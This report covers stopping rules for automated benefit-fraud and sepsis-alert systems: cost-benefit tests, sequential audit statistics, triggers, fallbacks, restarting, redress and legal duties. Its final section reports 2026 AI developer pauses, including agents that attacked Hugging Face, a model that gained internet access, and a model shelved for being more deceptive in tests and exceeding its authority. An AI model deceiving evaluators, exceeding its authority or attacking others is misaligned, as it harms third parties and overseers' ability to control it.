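In the agency's case, by contrast, the harm exceeds the benefit. With the amounts used earlier, the 140 correct suspensions bring a benefit of £112,000, while the 860 wrongful ones do £430,000 of harm. The agency can conclude without an audit that it should stop suspending people on these flags. It can keep the software, though, if it asks for evidence and continues paying people in the meantime. The same flags would then bring a benefit of £84,000 and do £34,400 of harm.

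| | Sepsis alert | Fraud flag that stops payments |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss during a pause | Patients get treatment later | Public funds lose money |
| People a false alarm hurts | Patients, who may also benefit from the alert | Entitled households, who gain little |
| Repairing a missed case | Often impossible | Possible if the agency can recover the money |
| Better first step | Audit while running | Pay while asking for evidence |

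Different facts would reverse these answers. If the hospital found that its alert only identified patients whom doctors were already treating, as the first Epic model mostly seemed to do at Michigan, a pause would do patients very little harm. If the agency's flags were as reliable as the shared bank account described earlier, the agency would have good reason to keep suspending payments.

The tests can still give different answers for the same system. Suppose the agency improves its system until 75% of flags are right, just above the 70% at which suspending is better than asking for evidence. On 1,000 flags, immediate suspension saves £150,000 more than asking for evidence first and does £115,000 more harm, a net gain of £35,000. The government's side of the *Mathews* balance looks stronger too. Scanlon would still side with the 250 entitled households. The agency would gain only £140 for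 each household it left without income for two weeks, which is too little to justify a harm it could avoid by writing to them first.

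## Writing a stopping rule, pausing and restarting

Before launch, a deployer should turn its own judgement of the harms its system might do into a stopping rule. The rule states what staff will count, how high the count may go, what happens if it goes higher, and who decides.

### Why the rule comes before the launch

Before launch, a deployer can decide what error rate it would accept without knowing its own rate. Once results come in, it has reasons to find them acceptable, because it has already paid for the software and trained the staff. People often let money they can't recover (a *sunk cost*) influence whether they carry on. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play executives funding a division of a company. When the division did badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more new money than students who had inherited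 someone else's choice. The official who launched a system is therefore a poor judge of whether to stop it.

Savings targets make stopping even harder, as they did for Robodebt's officials. A contract that promises a supplier several years of fees or a share of the money recovered can do the same. Before signing, the deployer should negotiate the right to suspend the system without penalty, because it will have little bargaining power afterwards.

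One objection to a stopping rule is that nobody can foresee every problem. An agency may set a limit on wrongful suspensions and then discover that the system's worst fault is a letter nobody understands. Managers should therefore be free to stop earlier than the rule requires. To continue past the limit, they should have to publish their reasons and get the agreement of someone outside the project. A hospital may want the same check on early stops, because patients can also die when a useful alert is switched off.

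### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Large clinical trials usually have a *data monitoring committee*, a group of doctors and statisticians independent of the trial's sponsor. During the trial, they look at the results for each treatment, which the trial's own doctors can't see. They can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment does harm, if it clearly works, or if the trial has no realistic chance of showing anything.

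The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed how valuable this can be. Many American doctors were giving heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent deaths. The trial stopped two of the drugs in 1989 on its committee's advice. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so a doctor who monitored only those would have thought the treatment was working.

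Looking at results repeatedly creates a statistical problem. If a treatment has no effect, one analysis at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of suggesting that it does. If the committee looks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false stop rises to about 14%. (It would be 23% if each look used entirely new patients, but later looks include the earlier patients too.)

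Statisticians solve this by demanding stronger evidence at each look than a single test would need. Stuart Pocock proposed the same stricter significance level every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979), proposed levels that start extremely strict and then relax. Both methods keep the overall chance of a false stop at 5%.

| Look | Pocock's level | O'Brien and Fleming's level |
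|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries suit a trial designed to show a benefit, because early results from a few patients often exaggerate it. They are less suitable for detecting harm. If an agency tolerated 5% wrongful actions and reviewed the results after every 100 audited cases, it could stop at the first review only if it had found about 15 or more wrongful actions. Monitoring committees often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit, and a deployer that suspends people's income should probably do the same.

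Abraham Wald devised another method during the Second World War, for inspecting military supplies, and described it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). An inspector using his test can check the result after every item without raising the risk of a wrong decision. The test also suits a deployer that doesn't know how many times it will check its results.

### A weekly audit of 100 cases

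Suppose the imaginary benefit agency has improved its system and review until only about 5% of its adverse actions are wrongful. It will tolerate that rate but not 10%, which is close to the limit that Blackstone's ratio implies. Every week, auditors re-examine a random sample of 100 adverse actions. The agency accepts a 5% risk of stopping the system when the true rate is 5%, and a 5% risk of passing it when the true rate is 10%.

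Wald's test compares how well the two rates explain the audit results. A wrongful case is twice as likely if the rate is 10% as if it is 5%. A sound case is slightly less likely, at 90% instead of 95%. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into points that the auditors can add up:

$$\text{wrongful: } \ln\frac{0.10}{0.05} = 0.693 \qquad \text{sound: } \ln\frac{0.90}{0.95} = -0.054$$

The score starts at zero. The agency stops when it rises above

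$$\ln\frac{1-0.05}{0.05} = \ln 19 = 2.94$$

At that point the results are at least 19 times as likely under a rate of 10% as under a rate of 5%. If the score falls below −2.94, the evidence is equally strong in the system's favour, and the agency can declare the rate tolerable.

If the auditors find ten wrongful cases in the first week, the score is 10 × 0.693 − 90 × 0.054, or 2.07, and the agency carries on. If they find ten more in the second week, the score rises to 4.13 and the agency stops. If they find twelve in the first week instead, the score is 3.56 and the agency stops at once.

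Staff don't need logarithms to apply the rule, because the agency can print the limits in advance.

| Cases audited so far | Stop if wrongful cases reach | Declare tolerable if wrongful cases are no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 3 |
| 200 | 19 | 10 |
| 300 | 26 | 17 |
| 400 | 33 | 25 |

An ordinary test with the same error risks would need about 290 cases before anyone could draw a conclusion. Wald's test, applied case by case, needs about half as many on average. Checking the score only once a week makes Wald's test a little slower but reduces the risk of a false stop to between 1% and 2%, because there are fewer checks at which the score could be over the limit by luck.

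The rule works much faster when wrongful actions are very common. If 66% of adverse actions were wrongful, as at the agency before these improvements, the score would usually pass the limit after about seven cases. An agency in that position should add up the points more often than once a week.

### What the score can miss

The score rises on average only if the auditors find more than about 7.2% of cases wrongful. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the auditors miss 30% of the wrongful cases. They will find only 7%, the score will drift slightly downwards, and the agency may eventually declare an intolerable system tolerable. The agency could plant a few cases with known answers in the audit to estimate what share of wrongful cases the auditors miss, then adjust its limits.

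A long good record can also delay the detection of a new fault. If the auditors find five wrongful cases a week for ten weeks and the agency keeps adding to the score, it falls to −16.7. If the rate then doubles, the score will take about ten more weeks to reach the limit. Wald's test would have ended in the second week with the rate classed as "tolerable", so an agency that wants continuous monitoring has to keep restarting the test. The usual solution is the *cumulative sum* method, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The agency resets the score to zero whenever it falls below zero, so a doubling of the rate typically stops the system in about two weeks.

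This also means more false stops, because each fresh start is another chance for bad luck to trigger one. At a true rate of exactly 5%, the agency would stop wrongly about once every two years. Raising the limit would make false stops less frequent, but real faults would then take longer to detect.

Separate scores for different regions or groups would reveal problems that an overall score hides. But five such scores, each with a 5% risk of a false stop, have a combined risk of up to 23%. Reducing each score's risk to 1% means raising the limit to 4.55. If a group's true rate is 10% and only 20 of its cases are audited each week, its score would take about 11 weeks to reach that limit, which is another reason to draw extra cases from small groups.

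Harm also continues while the auditors work. Suppose the agency takes 400 adverse actions a week, and auditors need three weeks to learn whether a household was entitled to its money. If the wrongful rate rises to 10%, the agency will need about two weeks of cases and three weeks of waiting to detect the rise. By then it will have wrongly acted against about 200 households, twice as many as at the tolerable rate. It should also watch for signs that appear sooner, such as unanswered calls and unopened replies, and slow its intake when they get worse.

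A hospital can use the same method, but it has to count more than one kind of error. If it counted only needless antibiotic courses, an alert that hardly ever fired could satisfy the rule. So it might audit the antibiotic courses that followed alerts and separately count the sepsis cases that the alert missed.

### Harms that need no statistics

Some harms should stop a system the first time they happen. Hospitals already treat certain surgical errors this way. The National Health Service in England keeps a list of "never events", which are errors that should not happen if staff follow existing safeguards, such as operating on the wrong part of the body. A benefit agency's list might include an eviction after benefits were wrongly suspended, a death that may be connected with a wrongful suspension, and any adverse action taken without the promised human review. Credible legal advice that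 the system is unlawful should also stop it, because officials who received such advice about Robodebt continued the scheme for years.

A single case can be strong evidence that a safeguard has failed. Suppose a safeguard, such as a phone call before every suspension, keeps evictions to one in 100,000 actions when it works, and the rate is one in 1,000 when it has failed. One eviction in the first 1,000 actions is then about 37 times as likely if the safeguard has failed as if it is working. An official who had thought there was a 5% chance of failure should now put it at about 66%.

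This reasoning depends on the harm being very rare in a system that works properly. The hospital might list an alert that fails to run for several hours without anyone noticing, or a software update that assigns one patient's results to another. The reasoning doesn't apply to every death from sepsis, because even a good alert misses some patients, and a hospital that switched it off after each death would hardly ever have it on. Nor does it apply to a drug reaction that the hospital expected and weighed beforehand.

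One shocking case could end a system that does more good than harm, so a stop of this kind should be short and cover only what the fault could affect. The deployer might give investigators three days to find out whether the system contributed, and resume if it didn't. At a benefit agency, a mistaken three-day halt in suspensions does very little harm. On a ward, it could delay someone's treatment, so the hospital should have a shorter list of events that trigger a stop and keep other checks ready.

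### Steps short of switching off

A deployer can often reduce the harm without giving up everything the system does. The right step depends on what has gone wrong.

| Response | When it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | The weakest flags cause most of the wrongful actions | The system misses more true cases |
| Make flags advisory | Flags are better than chance but too weak to justify action | Reviewers may follow them anyway |
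| Halt adverse actions | Too many actions are wrongful | People already affected stay affected |
| Cap new cases | Staff can't keep up with reviews or replies | The share of errors may stay the same |
| Switch off | Flags are no better than chance, or nobody understands the fault | Staff need another way to find cases |

Raising the threshold helps only if flags with higher scores are still more likely to be right. It would have done little for Michigan's MiDAS system, which based accusations on wrongly averaged earnings. A cap on adverse actions limits the damage without necessarily making any decision better. If an agency cuts its adverse actions from 400 a week to 100 and 10% are still wrongful, it will wrong ten households a week instead of 40, but the harm to each of the ten will be just as severe.

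When a benefit agency crosses its limit, the best first response is usually to halt adverse actions. The system can keep flagging claims and auditors can keep checking them, so the agency learns what went wrong while it continues to pay everyone. A hospital has no exact equivalent, because it can't refuse antibiotics to everyone with an alert. It could instead require a doctor to examine the patient before prescribing, move the alert from a pop-up to a worklist, or return the system to silent mode.

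A deployer can also attach a milder response to a lower score. If the true rate is 5% and the agency never resets the score, the chance that it ever reaches a level *x* is at most

$$e^{-x}$$

That is 22% for a score of 1.5 and 5% for a score of 2.94. A false warning at 1.5 would do little damage if it only made the agency double its audit sample, but it would do more damage if it led to an alert being removed from a ward.

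A rule that allows several responses to the same trigger gives managers an excuse to keep choosing the mildest. The rule should name one response for each trigger and set a date for checking whether that response worked. If the agency raises its threshold and the score crosses the limit again, the agency should halt adverse actions rather than raise the threshold a little further.

### Who can stop the system and what replaces it

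A data monitoring committee normally only makes recommendations, which the sponsor can reject. A deployer can make the stop binding. It should give the authority to call it to a named person who has no savings target and did not sponsor the project, with a deputy for nights and weekends. That person should get the audit results directly from the auditors so that no manager can hold them back, as a manager did with the briefing on Robodebt's pilot.

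Front-line staff, such as nurses and caseworkers, should also be able to hold a case immediately when they see the system harming someone, and to ask for a wider stop. If the person in charge doesn't answer within a day, the wider stop should take effect. Restarting should be harder than stopping and should require approval from someone who wasn't involved in the decision to launch.

The deployer also has to test whether the stop works. Switching off a model may not cancel letters already waiting in a mailing system or suspensions already scheduled in another program. An agency can test this by entering made-up claims, pausing them, and checking whether any letters or suspensions still go through.

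The fallback has to be ready before anyone needs it. On a ward, it is usually regular checks by nurses, with a paper or electronic chart that shows when to call a doctor. If a 30-bed ward needed six extra five-minute checks per patient per day, it would need 15 more hours of nursing time a day. A hospital that has cut staff since it installed the alert may not have those hours, and would then be unable to follow its stopping rule. Staff who joined after the installation may never have worked without the alert, so they need to practice using the fallback.

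A benefit agency's fallback is easier. It can pay claims as usual, keep its ordinary identity and evidence checks, and review a random sample. It will lose some money but may recover part of it. It can keep a narrow manual check, with prompt hearings, for fraud that spreads quickly, such as many claims naming one bank account, while the rest of the system is off.

### Restarting

The deployer should write the conditions for restarting into the original rule, because the pressure to resume is strongest during a pause. Before restarting, it has to find the cause of the problem and test the repair on the cases that went wrong. A repair can fix those cases but cause errors in others, so the deployer should then run the system in silent mode on fresh cases.

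During the pause, reviewers at the imaginary agency could decide what they would do about each flag without anyone acting on it. Auditors would start a new score at zero and check 100 of the proposed adverse actions a week. The agency would resume only when the score fell below −2.94. Three or fewer wrongful cases in the first 100 would be enough to resume, and there is less than a 1% chance of finding so few if the true rate of wrongful cases is still 10%. A system with a true rate of 5% would usually need two or three weeks to reach the threshold.

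The new audit also helps if nobody can find a cause. The stop may have been bad luck, in which case fresh cases will probably look acceptable. The agency shouldn't decide during the pause that 10% was tolerable after all. If it has good reasons to change its limit, it should get independent approval and publish the old limit beside the new one.

Real use should then resume under a cap that rises only as results come in, as in a first rollout. HMRC restarted at 50 enquiries a week.

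### Repairing harm already done

A pause doesn't undo wrongful actions already taken. The agency should first restore payments, with arrears, then cancel any debts and penalties and remove fraud markers from people's records. It should contact everyone the same fault could have affected, not only those who appealed.

The fault began before the score crossed the limit, so the agency should audit samples from earlier weeks until it reaches a period when the rate was tolerable, and re-examine the adverse actions taken since then. Re-examining four weeks of actions, at 400 a week and 40 minutes each, would take about 1,070 hours. Continuing to pay people while they wait for this check would spare entitled households a second period without money.

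An automatic payment for each week without income would reach more people than compensation they have to apply for. The payment would undercompensate someone who lost a home, so the agency should let people claim more. The agency should also reopen expired appeal periods, because people couldn't reasonably have appealed on the ground that the system was faulty before the agency admitted it.

A hospital has to find the patients it missed as well as those it treated needlessly. If an alert failed for a weekend, doctors should review everyone who was on the affected wards, starting with those still in hospital. In England, providers have a legal *duty of candour* to tell patients when care has caused significant harm and to apologise.

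### Legal duties to stop

The EU's AI Act will require deployers to monitor high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it according to its instructions may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. They must also inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Like the Act's oversight duties, the duty to suspend applies from December 2027 to public benefits and from August 2028 to medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

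The article gives no error rate at which a risk becomes unacceptable. A deployer's own stopping rule could fill this gap, because an agency whose score has crossed its limit can hardly say it had no reason to think there was a risk. This gives cautious deployers an incentive to write vague rules, which are harder to use against them. But an agency that measured nothing would breach its duty to monitor.

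American federal agencies must already "safely discontinue" any use of "high-impact" AI that doesn't follow the minimum practices in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to government services. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment with an independent reviewer, continued monitoring, trained staff and a chance to appeal. Agencies had 365 days to document compliance, a deadline that passed on 3 April 2026.

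The memorandum's firm trigger for stopping AI is a missing safeguard, which is easier to establish than an excessive error rate. However, an agency could follow all the practices and still make wrong decisions about a large share of claimants. Vought also tells agencies to plan for stopping AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but lets them set that level. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Limited pilots are exempt if they meet certain conditions.

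The duty has other gaps. It doesn't bind private hospitals or the states, which run food stamps and unemployment insurance. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a federal version of Robodebt. Because the memorandum creates no rights for the public, a claimant can't rely on it alone to make an agency stop.

### AI developers' pauses in 2026

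AI developers have also had to decide when to stop, and they set only some of their triggers in advance. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI had set capability thresholds for extra safeguards in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in part of its training, partly because a coming model, Astra, might have reached the top threshold for hacking ability and partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Although that threshold already existed, OpenAI later said the pause applied a general commitment to slow or stop when a risk was unacceptable,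 which leaves much to judgement. Under a newer, more precise rule, OpenAI staff should pause an activity if monitoring reports a likely critical breach and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In September, after a model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and exceeded its authority. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, but gave no figure for that bar. A successor, GPT-6.2, came out in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping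 Prior Release* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, but it has set no measure of that progress. OpenAI has since proposed that all developers prove their safeguards before crossing shared capability limits, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce them.
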